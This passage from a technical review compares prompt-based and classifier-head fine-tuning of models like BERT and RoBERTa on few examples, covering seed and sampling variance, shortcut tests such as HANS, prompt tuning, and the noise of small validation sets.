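A prompt adds no random weights, so its kernel is the same for every seed. A kernel classifier fitted with a penalty on its size has a single best solution, whatever the order of the examples. If fine-tuning followed the kernel exactly and reached that solution, the seed would hardly matter, though a different set of examples would still produce a different classifier. Malladi and colleagues prove no bound on seed variance.

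The scores on the 14 tasks are compatible with this. With a prompt and 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier's standard deviation over the five samples averaged 2.9 points, compared with 2.6 for fine-tuning by gradient descent. The kernel classifier's was smaller on six tasks and larger on eight. The kernel classifier uses no dropout or shuffling, so nearly all its spread must come from the training and validation examples. Much of the spread in prompt-based fine-tuning may have the same source, though the two methods may respond differently to the same sample.

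Lu and colleagues make the most direct claim about sampling variance. They claim to prove that ordinary fine-tuning fails because it overfits unrepresentative examples, but their only support is a diagram of possible decision boundaries and a small experiment. They describe the idea that prompts make fine-tuning less dependent on the sample as an assumption.

A formal stability bound does exist for fine-tuning without prompts. Fu, So and Collier (2023), in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model*, measure stability by how far the final weights move, on average, when somebody removes one of the n training examples. If w₀ stands for the pretrained weights and w* for the best ones, their bound for training the whole model is proportional to

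√‖w₀ − w*‖ / n

The bound is tighter when there are more examples or when the starting point is closer to the solution, w*. If a prompt cut the distance to w* to a quarter, the bound would halve, but nobody has shown that a prompt does this. The assumptions also fit few-shot training badly. The proof requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around w*, but with hundreds of millions of weights and 32 examples, the training loss barely changes in many directions. As the smallest curvature approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

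Fu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the weights of a head on a frozen encoder change direction. One part of the bound shrinks with more examples and a wider margin between the classes. The other part shrinks as the number of training steps t grows, in proportion to log log t / log t, so going from 1,000 steps to a million reduces it by only about a third. Mosbach and colleagues got a far larger improvement on CoLA from their repaired recipe, so this bound can't account for that improvement.

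Both bounds describe the effect of removing a training example, which is closer to sampling variance than to seed variance. But the main experiments vary the seed, with ten runs of RoBERTa-base on each of 11 tasks. To start closer to the solution, Fu and colleagues trained the model to predict hidden words in the task's own texts, without labels, before fine-tuning it. This narrowed the spread on eight of the tasks and reduced the average standard deviation from 2.6 to 2.2 points.

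They also trained 50 heads at once and averaged them. This comes close to a test of the two-class calculation, because the heads' random starting weights partly cancel in the average while whatever the heads learn in common remains. The average standard deviation fell from 2.6 to 2.1 points, about as much as with the extra training on unlabelled text. In a separate experiment that perturbed the training data on five tasks, using 50 heads reduced the standard deviation from 2.8 to 2.1 points.

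## Tests for reliance on superficial cues

Drawing new training examples from the same dataset can't expose a misleading cue that runs throughout it, so researchers build diagnostic sets in which the cue often suggests the wrong answer. This work, mostly on entailment and paraphrase, shows that RoBERTa learns much the same shortcut whether it is trained with a prompt or a classification head.

### A shortcut that ordinary tests miss

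The text "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of the claim "The actor paid the judge", but the claim doesn't follow from it, because the judge paid the actor. The claim does follow from "The judge was paid by the actor". The two texts contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that only checks for shared words gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong.

This mistake barely lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the pairs in MNLI's training set in which the text contains all the claim's words. Entailment was the right answer for 2,158 of them and wrong for 261, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 counterexamples make up 0.07% of the training set. If they are equally rare among the 9,815 validation examples, a model that gets all of them wrong loses less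 than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. About half of the counterexamples also have a negation in the text but not in the claim ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could get those right with a second shortcut that links negation to contradiction.

A small training set is even less likely to contain a counterexample to the link between word overlap and entailment. About 3% of 48-example samples from MNLI contain one. The link holds throughout MNLI, unlike patterns that appear by chance in a small sample.

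McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a diagnostic set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. It tests three versions of the shortcut:

- Lexical overlap: the claim rearranges words from the text, as in the example of the actor and the judge.
- Subsequence: the claim is an unbroken run of words from the text, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
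- Constituent: the claim is a complete grammatical unit of the text, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

HANS combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment". Entailment is correct for half the pairs, so a model that always chooses it scores 50%.

### Equal scores on MNLI, unequal scores on HANS

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, changing only the head's starting weights and the order of the data. Each run made three passes over the full training set of about 393,000 examples. The table gives accuracies over the 100 runs. The HANS rows cover only pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

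| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI validation set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| – extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 |

The pair about the actor and the judge is one of the passive sentences, and the best run got only 4% of these right. On examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, every run scored at least 93% on each of the three versions.

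On MNLI, two runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average, and one could not tell from their accuracies which model could distinguish subject from object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reported that BERT scored 0% on examples with swapped subjects and objects, but a run with another seed reached 66%, so the 0% does not establish a basic inability.

Random errors can't explain why the runs' scores vary this much. If the runs were equally good and made independent errors on the 5,000 lexical-overlap pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, but the measured standard deviation is 12 points. The optimiser is also an unlikely cause, because the bias correction that BERT's optimiser omits matters little in a run this long.

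McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well and that the seed determines which one training reaches. This would also explain why the RTE runs had equal training loss but unequal validation scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models* (2023) reports later evidence for this idea, finding that the runs that did well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of low loss.

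BERT's reliance on overlap still shows up in recent tests. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on all of MNLI with three seeds each. BERT averaged 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa averaged 74.5%. To test whether the models use a cue, the researchers had a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue without changing the correct answer, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the class associated with the cue fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa on six. Removing a cue can change other things in a sentence, so the measured drops are upper limits on the cues' effects.

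### Which words drive few-shot predictions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, looked for superficial cues in models trained on very little data. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base without prompts on up to 1% of three datasets. Before training, the models gave nearly every text the same label. Chen and colleagues measured this with

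PB = | (T₁ − T₂)/(T₁ + T₂) − (D₁ − D₂)/(D₁ + D₂) |

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of predictions for the most and least predicted classes, and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of test examples that really belong to them. On a balanced dataset, PB is 1 if every text gets the same label and 0 if the predictions are balanced.

On IMDB, a set of film reviews, BERT's PB was 0.97 before training. Training on nine examples reduced it to 0.41 and raised accuracy from 49.7% to 60.3%. With about 100 examples, PB was 0.05 and accuracy was 84.7%. The initial bias is probably weak evidence of what BERT knows about sentiment. If the summary vectors of different reviews are similar, a head with random weights will assign nearly all of them to the same class.

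To find out which words drove the predictions, Chen and colleagues used a method called sampling Shapley. It adds the words of a text one at a time in a random order, records how much each word changes the probability of the predicted class, and averages over many orders. They kept the ten most important tokens in each of 1,000 IMDB reviews and ranked them for each predicted class y by local mutual information:

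LMI(e, y) = p(e, y) · log( p(y | e) / p(y) )

Here p(e, y) is the share of all important tokens that are token e and come from a review with prediction y. With nine training examples, the top tokens for negative predictions were frequent tokens unrelated to sentiment, such as stop words. With about 100 examples, they included "bad", "worst" and "terrible", although "and" and the full stop still ranked high for positive predictions.

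Sampling Shapley finds words that matter to the model. When Chen and colleagues deleted up to ten of the top-ranked words from a review, BERT's probability for its original prediction fell by 0.41 on average, compared with less than 0.1 for three other explanation methods. But the test favours Shapley, which also works by leaving words out. The models were also trained on 1% of the data, so the result doesn't show that the explanations are equally reliable for models trained on nine examples.

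The ranking also favours common tokens. Suppose half of all the important tokens come from reviews that the model classifies as negative. If the full stop makes up 5% of the important tokens and 60% of its occurrences are in those reviews, it scores 0.0055. If "terrible" makes up 0.5% and 95% of its occurrences are in those reviews, it scores only 0.0030. Stop words can therefore rank above words that are more strongly associated with a prediction.

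Stop words unrelated to sentiment couldn't have raised accuracy by 11 points on 25,000 unseen reviews. Either some of the stop words correlate with sentiment across IMDB, or the model also used more relevant words that didn't show up in the ranking. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a few-shot score as proof of understanding, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from irrelevant words.

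Chen and colleagues' tests on other datasets are easier to interpret. After fine-tuning on about 550 SNLI examples, BERT scored 69.1% on SNLI but only 38.3% on MNLI, which has the same task but different texts. Random guessing would score about 33% on MNLI. The sentiment model trained on about 100 IMDB reviews scored higher on Yelp reviews (88.2%) than on IMDB.

### Prompted models before and after training

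Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested whether a prompt prevents the overlap shortcut. They trained RoBERTa-large with Gao and colleagues' template, using six training-set sizes from 16 to 512 examples per class and five samples of each size. The diagnostic sets were HANS for MNLI, the Scramble Test for SNLI, and PAWS for the question pairs of QQP. A typical PAWS pair is "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and the same question with the names swapped. The table compares the prompted model's scores before training with median scores after training on 512 examples per class.

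| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt with penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Classifier head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Training raised the ordinary scores by more than 30 points but lowered all three diagnostic scores. On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, the median score fell below 10% where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and reached 100% where it gives the right one. Before training, the prompted model scored 62.6% on HANS, which is modest because guessing gives 50% there, compared with 33% on MNLI. But a model that always gave the same answer could not exceed 50%, so the prompted model had some ability to avoid the shortcut, and training removed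 most of it.

The same happened with three automatically searched templates and with three smaller or older models. The HANS score dropped in the first passes over the examples and then levelled off, so longer training on the same examples made little further difference. Utama and colleagues conclude that the number of examples matters more than the number of steps, because a larger sample has more pairs that support the shortcut. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that models do abandon the overlap shortcut with longer training, but they trained on entire datasets, which contain at least some counterexamples.

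Utama and colleagues treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting and add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights θ*:

L = α L_CE + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

They set λ to 5,000 and increased α during training. Over 1,000 steps, α would rise from 0.002 to 0.98, so the penalty dominates at first and the labels dominate later. This recovered about 70% of the performance lost on HANS and just over a third of that lost on PAWS and the Scramble Test, but lowered scores on the ordinary tests by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The benefit was greatest at around 32 examples per class. Freezing the lowest 18 of the 24 layers worked less well. It protected the HANS score but lowered the MNLI score by nearly eight points and made the Scramble Test result worse.

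Zhang and colleagues had earlier found almost no benefit from a similar penalty when they fine-tuned BERT with an untrained head. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, and an untrained head has no ability at the task for a penalty to preserve. Forgetting explains little about BERT's failed runs, but it plausibly describes what happens when a prompted model trains successfully.

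### Within the training distribution or beyond it

Prompts improve accuracy on new kinds of text as well as familiar ones, but they help little when a familiar cue points to the wrong label. In Gao and colleagues' 2020 experiments, switching from a head to a prompt raised accuracy by about 23 points on both the familiar and the new genres of MNLI. In Utama and colleagues' comparison at 512 examples per class, the prompt beat the head by 2.9 points on MNLI and 2.2 on HANS, where both methods scored close to 50%. The comparison is less useful with fewer labels, because the head was unstable and its accuracy was close to chance.

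Part of the gain on new text reflects higher accuracy overall. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) compares BERT-base with a head and with a prompt, and tests whether a model does better on other datasets than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. By this standard, prompts helped on average, but only with few labels, and the benefit was gone by about 1,000 examples for entailment and 130 for sentiment. Models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI showed no such benefit at any training-set size. In question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) likewise found that few-shot models trained with a prompt held up better on new data than other fine-tuned models.

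Studies of deliberate attacks, which make small changes to a text to cause an error, disagree on whether prompting makes models more robust. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) found prompted models considerably more robust than models with a head, with few labels or many. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports that few-shot prompting leaves models more vulnerable. The difference may come from what each compares against. A few-shot prompted model can be more robust than a model with a head trained on the same examples and still less robust than a model trained on a full dataset.

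Recent few-shot results are better on sentiment than on entailment, but they vary across datasets. In *SALAD* (2025), a prompted RoBERTa-large trained in an 8-shot setting scored 92.2% on its own dataset, 93.5% on Yelp, 82.6% on SST-2 and 72.4% on tweets. The experiment did not compare it with a model that used a classifier head.

### Larger models and newer tests

Model size may matter more than the prompt. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used prompts to fine-tune OPT, a family of next-word models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, on 16 examples. The smallest models did poorly on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and more data didn't help them. Many of the larger models did as well on it as on RTE or MNLI, and improved with more data. The paper attributes the contrast with Utama and colleagues' results to the size of RoBERTa-large,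 which has about 350 million weights. On RTE, prompts gave better overall results than a new head.

Results still varied widely between samples and depended heavily on when training stopped. When the researchers chose the stopping point by accuracy on the training task, only the largest models did well on HANS. Fifty HANS examples were enough to find a good stopping point, but anyone who had those examples could also train on them.

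Success on HANS doesn't guarantee success on other test sets. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained OPT and the newer OLMo2 with prompts and LoRA on up to 128 examples, then tested them on seven other datasets. The table gives means over three runs with 128 SNLI examples. All tasks have two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
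| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 30 billion weights | 96.1 | 86.0 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion weights | 98.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

OPT transfers well to MNLI but is no better than guessing on PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues also tracked scores during training and controlled for accuracy on the training task. The remaining correlation between scores on different tests was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, depending on the model. A single diagnostic set is therefore weak evidence about overall generalisation.

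Shortcuts also persist in models that have far more than a few dozen labels. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from entailment examples and tested fine-tuned encoders and large language models. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a set collected to fool entailment models. To rule out memorised test items, the researchers wrote 368 new ones. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its cues, so the cues seem to be responsible.

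## How much variance remains with prompts, and how small validation sets hide it

Even on ordinary test sets, where shortcuts do little harm, results with a prompt vary considerably by chance. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their results still varied widely, and later experiments found large differences between runs with the same prompts and the same 32 examples. Identifying the good runs and prompts in advance would solve the problem, but 32 validation examples are rarely enough to do so.

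### Seeds and samples measured separately

In *MEAL*, Köksal, Schick and Schütze (2022) measured seed variance and sampling variance separately for prompt-based fine-tuning. For each of five tasks, they drew five training sets, of 32 examples for a two-class task and more for the others. They trained ALBERT-xxlarge 20 times on each set with different seeds, which changed only the order of the examples and the dropout. On RTE, two runs on the same 32 examples differed by as much as 23.5 points, and results from different training sets differed by up to 13.7.

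They also averaged the predictions of five runs at a time, which removes much of the seed's effect, and compared these averages across training sets. The figures are standard deviations in points.

| Task | Across seeds, single model | Across seeds, five models averaged | Across training sets, five models averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 4.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| SST-2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| SST-5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
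| TREC | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| MRPC | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Average | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The last column still contains some seed variance. After subtracting it, the standard deviation due to the training sets is about 2.5 points, compared with 2.3 points due to the seed of a single model. So the two sources seem to matter about equally here, though five training sets per task give only a rough estimate.

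### Bad runs that fit the training data

In MEAL's experiments, every run learned its training examples, even the runs that performed badly, whereas BERT's failed runs never did. Two RTE runs on the same examples both reached a training loss near zero, yet one scored 71.5% on the validation set and the other 58.5%. Köksal and colleagues mapped the loss for weighted combinations of these two models and the pretrained model. They found a large region with a training loss below 0.0001, but most of it had poor validation accuracy. This looks like the second problem that Mosbach and colleagues described, in which runs that train successfully differ in how well they generalise.

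The repaired BERT recipe helps less with prompts. Köksal and colleagues tried it, training for 50 passes over the data instead of 10, with a warm-up and a tenth of the learning rate. For a single model trained on several prompts, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.3 to 0.3 points, and average accuracy slipped from 71.8% to 71.1%. With a separate model for each prompt, average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 69.3%, with a drop of 7.3 points on TREC.

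They advise against the recipe for this reason. But the loss may come more from the low learning rate than from the long training. Fifty passes at a tenth of the rate add up to half as much as ten passes at the full rate, so the weights may have moved less. Somebody who mainly wants consistent results might accept losing 0.7 points for a spread seven times narrower.

### What each part of MEAL contributes

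MEAL trains on several prompts at once, averages runs, and chooses which examples to label. With ALBERT, these changes add 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 points respectively, raising the average over the five tasks from 71.6% to 73.9%. With RoBERTa-large, they add 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 points.

In multi-prompt training, one model learns from every example in four different templates, and its prediction for a new text is the average over the four. The single-prompt method trains a separate model for each template and averages their predictions. The standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 points for multi-prompt training and 1.1 for the single-prompt method, but averaging four independent scores would halve their standard deviation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on several prompts makes results less stable.

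Averaging the predictions of five runs roughly halves the spread across seeds, mostly by reducing the effect of bad runs. With one SST-2 training set, single models averaged 87.4% and the worst scored 77.6%, while groups of five averaged 88.5% and the worst group scored 87.8%. This method requires running five models on every new text. Averaging the models' weights instead produces a single model, which scored slightly higher with that training set (88.8%) but slightly lower across the five tasks (72.4% against 72.8%).

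Averaging runs can't make up for an unlucky choice of training examples, so MEAL also chooses which texts to label. It does this before any training:

1. The untrained model scores each unlabelled text with all four prompts. These scores form a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into eight groups.
2. MEAL draws a candidate training set evenly from the eight groups and measures how much the four prompts disagree about its texts.
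3. After 1,000 such draws, it keeps the candidate set with the most disagreement.

The chosen sets averaged 73.9% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 72.6% and 2.8 points for random sets. The gain is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Picking only the texts the model was most uncertain about did worse than random choice, as it had for heads in the PATRON experiments. Class balance also matters. About 68% of MRPC pairs are paraphrases. The one chosen set with a nearly even split scored 64.2%, while the other four averaged 71.2%.

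### Learned prompt vectors

Prompt tuning is a different method from prompt-based fine-tuning with a worded template. It freezes the whole model and trains only a series of vectors placed in front of the input. These vectors need not correspond to words, and they usually start at random values.

In *PPT*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights and, unlike BERT, generates the text that fills a gap. They used 32 training and 32 validation examples. The table gives the mean and standard deviation on SST-2.

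| What training changes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The whole model | 91.4 (0.8) |
| 100 vectors with random starting values | 70.5 (15.5) |
| 100 vectors that start as the vectors of real words | 57.0–58.9 (2.7–4.2) |
| 100 random vectors, with "It was ____." after the review | 87.6 (6.6) |
| 100 vectors pretrained on related tasks (PPT) | 93.5 (0.3) |

When prompt tuning started from random vectors, some seeds did no better than guessing. Starting from real words narrowed the spread, but only because nearly every run then did poorly. The same model varied by only 0.8 points when all its weights were tuned, so the 15.5-point spread comes from prompt tuning and is not evidence against worded templates. The instability also depends on the number of labelled examples. With the full SST-2 training set, prompt tuning scored 96.8% with a standard deviation of 0.1.

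PPT, short for pre-trained prompt tuning, gives the vectors a better starting point by first training them on tasks built from unlabelled text, such as judging whether one sentence follows another. For sentiment, Gu and colleagues had a small RoBERTa label the text after training it on Yelp reviews, so the 93.5% draws on far more than 32 labels. Those extra labels weren't essential, since another version, which learned only to pick the next sentence from a list, reached 94.4% with the same small spread. PPT did less to reduce the spread on other tasks. On CB it raised the average from 50.7 to 71.2, but the standard deviation also rose, from 4.1 to 6.2.

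*StablePT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this pretraining by keeping the random vectors out of the input. A frozen RoBERTa-base processes the text in a template made of words, and a new trainable layer takes its output and makes the prediction at the blank. The random vectors go into a second new layer, along with the first layer's output. An additional loss at the second layer pulls texts of the same class together, which also trains the first layer.

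With 64 training examples and ten seeds, StablePT scored 84.0% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Ordinary prompt tuning scored 62.3% (standard deviation 5.6) and a classifier head 80.1% (3.9). Without the second layer, StablePT's standard deviation rose to 2.0. The paper's headline gain of 7.2 points compares StablePT with the average of ten other methods. StablePT beat the best of them by 2.0 points.

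None of the ten was plain prompt-based fine-tuning with a template written in words. With RoBERTa-large, StablePT reached 88.2% on SST-2, while Gao and colleagues had reached 92.7% with half as many training examples by updating the whole model. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they give little reason to prefer StablePT where full fine-tuning is practical. Liu and colleagues say that changes in the training data still affect their results.

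Learned vectors remain unstable in recent work. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains them for a model that finds objects in images. Across three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score, and on one dataset the three runs scored 6.8, 11.6 and 15.0.

### What 32 validation examples can show

Few-shot studies usually choose the template, the learning rate and the stopping point by validation accuracy. A validation set is as noisy as a test set of the same size. For a true accuracy of 85% and 32 examples, the standard error is

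√(0.85 × 0.15 / 32) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 points. The three most natural templates that Gao and colleagues tried on SNLI differed by only 2.3 points.

The usual error bar of two standard errors is unreliable with only 32 examples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that such intervals tend to be too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets all 32 examples right, the interval has zero width. They recommend several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which stays sensible for small samples. For 27 correct answers out of 32, the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 93%.

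Comparing two prompts on the same 32 examples removes some of the noise, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the comparison. If only prompt A is right on 6% of all texts and only prompt B is right on 3%, A is three points more accurate. A then scores higher on about 60% of validation sets of this size, B scores higher on about 18%, and the two tie on the rest.

Comparing more prompts also makes the winning score misleading. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 85% and make independent errors, the best validation score among them will average about 94%. The winning prompt is no better than the others, and a different one would probably win on a new validation set.

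Some studies avoid this noise by choosing prompts and settings on hundreds or thousands of validation examples. This also hides the variance, because the reported results leave out the bad choices that someone with only 32 labels would often make.

### Choosing without extra labels

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that such studies don't really test few-shot learning, since anyone who had the extra labels could train on them. They tested two ways of choosing using only the training examples. Cross-validation divides the examples into parts and tests on each part after training on all the others. The other, based on the minimum description length principle, tests on each part after training only on the parts before it.

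Most of their experiments used models that predict the next word. Nine GPT models, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, completed factual statements after five solved examples in the input. Prompts selected with either method scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. For most model sizes, the prompt selected by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. No weights changed in these experiments, so they are weak evidence of how much the choice of prompt matters after fine-tuning.

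In one experiment, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a masked model, ALBERT, with ADAPET, a variant of PET, on four sets of 32 examples for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. They kept the prompt fixed and chose among 16 combinations of stopping point and share of hidden words. The average combination scored 73.9%, the one chosen by cross-validation 73.0%, and the best in hindsight 77.2%. Cross-validation therefore did no better than a random pick. Part of the gap to the best combination is due to luck, because the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

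Recent studies of image models found the same difficulty. In *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), the task was to choose among 577 versions of an image classifier, one of them unadapted. With validation sets of 32 shots or fewer, choosing the highest scorer, the usual method, did worse than using the unadapted model. In *LAMP* (2026), a new method trained on four satellite images per class gained 5 to 7 points over its baseline when its settings were chosen using 540 validation images per class. With one validation image per class, it fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

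### Which prompt advantages survive

None of this shows that prompts lose their lead over classifier heads, since a head also needs settings and a stopping point. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared the two under a stricter protocol. The protocol makes four random splits of 64 labelled examples, each with 32 for training and 32 for validation. It trains a model on each split with every candidate setting, then picks the setting with the best average validation score. The test score is the average across that setting's four models. To produce a classifier for actual use, one would retrain on all 64 examples.

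The protocol ranks settings better than cross-validation does. The rank correlation between validation and test scores averaged 0.72 with the protocol and 0.44 with cross-validation, which left only 16 examples for validation in each split. But the settings the protocol chose had an average test score of 79.0, barely above the 78.7 for cross-validation, probably because many of the settings were about equally good.

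The table gives average test scores over seven SuperGLUE tasks. P-tuning adds trainable vectors to the template while training the whole model, and FlipDA generates extra training examples.

| Method | ALBERT-xxlarge | DeBERTa-xxlarge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier head | 53.7 | 60.1 |
| PET, without unlabelled text | 70.7 | 79.0 |
| ADAPET | 74.4 | 79.0 |
| P-tuning | 71.8 | 79.5 |
| FlipDA | 72.6 | 80.4 |

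A prompt's advantage over a head is 17 points with ALBERT and 19 with DeBERTa, and the prompt was ahead on every task. Selection on a large validation set therefore can't account for the advantage. The seven tasks use nine measures, and the prompt's standard deviation was smaller than the head's on eight of them with ALBERT and on seven with DeBERTa. These standard deviations leave out part of the sampling variance, however, because all four splits come from the same 64 examples.

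Differences between prompting methods were much less robust. ADAPET's lead of nearly four points over PET disappeared with the larger model. On COPA, a task of picking the more likely cause or effect, PET had a published score of 95.0 with ALBERT, but Zheng and colleagues measured 81.8. On RTE, P-tuning had a published score of 76.5, but they measured 63.3. ADAPET and P-tuning also swapped places on two tasks.

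### Averaging prompts instead of choosing one

Schick and Schütze (2021) reply to Perez and colleagues in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, arguing that nobody needs to find the best prompt. They wrote 23 templates for each of three tasks (classifying news, reviews and questions) and trained RoBERTa-base on 10 or 100 examples without a validation set. The full PET procedure, in which the prompted models label 1,000 more texts to train a final classifier, consistently beat even the best single template.

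Four templates gave nearly the same result as all 23. When Schick and Schütze added templates of random words with random label words, accuracy barely changed, even when these made up more than half of the total. They also varied the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size. Only the learning rate mattered much, and the two values typically used in earlier work did best on all three tasks.

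The unlabelled text explains part of the improvement, because PET with one template also did much better than the average single template. A user without such text can generate it, since replacing the real texts with ones written by GPT-2 changed PET's accuracy by less than a point.

They then entered PET in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test labels. PET scored 69.6, GPT-3 62.7 and non-expert humans 73.5. This is good evidence that prompts work without a large validation set, but it isn't a direct comparison of prompts and heads. PET also used the test texts, without their labels, as its unlabelled data.

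Schick and Schütze had no validation set, so they treated a run as failed and restarted it if it got fewer than half of its training examples right or gave every text the same label. Those checks would catch the failures that BERT had in 2020, but they could easily miss MEAL's bad runs, which fitted their training examples and still did poorly on new ones. Averaging over runs helps with those bad runs without anyone having to identify them.

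The same idea works for training settings. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* averages an image model's predictions over several learning rates and training lengths instead of choosing one combination. With one satellite photograph per class, nine individual combinations had a mean accuracy of 60.0%, and the best reached 71.0%. The averaged predictions reached 70.7% without any validation labels. On aircraft photographs, they reached 63.3%, compared with 61.9% for the best individual combination.

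### What a few-shot result should report

Perez and colleagues list several rules for studies of this kind, and the experiments on seeds and samples suggest a few more. A reader can judge a few-shot result only if the study gives the following:

- **Seeds and samples.** Several seeds on each of several training sets, with a separate standard deviation for each source. All the methods under comparison should use the same training sets.
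- **The selection rule.** Every prompt and setting that the researchers tried, and how they chose among them. Validation examples count as labels, so a method with 32 training and 32 validation examples has used 64. Settings from earlier papers aren't free either if somebody tuned them on the same benchmark.
- **The full spread.** The score of every run, or at least the worst run and the number of failed ones. On the SST-2 training set where MEAL's single models averaged 87.4%, the average gives no hint that one of them scored 77.6%.
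- **The unit of deployment.** If users are meant to average five models, the relevant spread is between groups of five, and the cost should include all five.

Ten training sets with five seeds each give 50 runs per method and task, far fewer than Dodge and colleagues ran in their grid.
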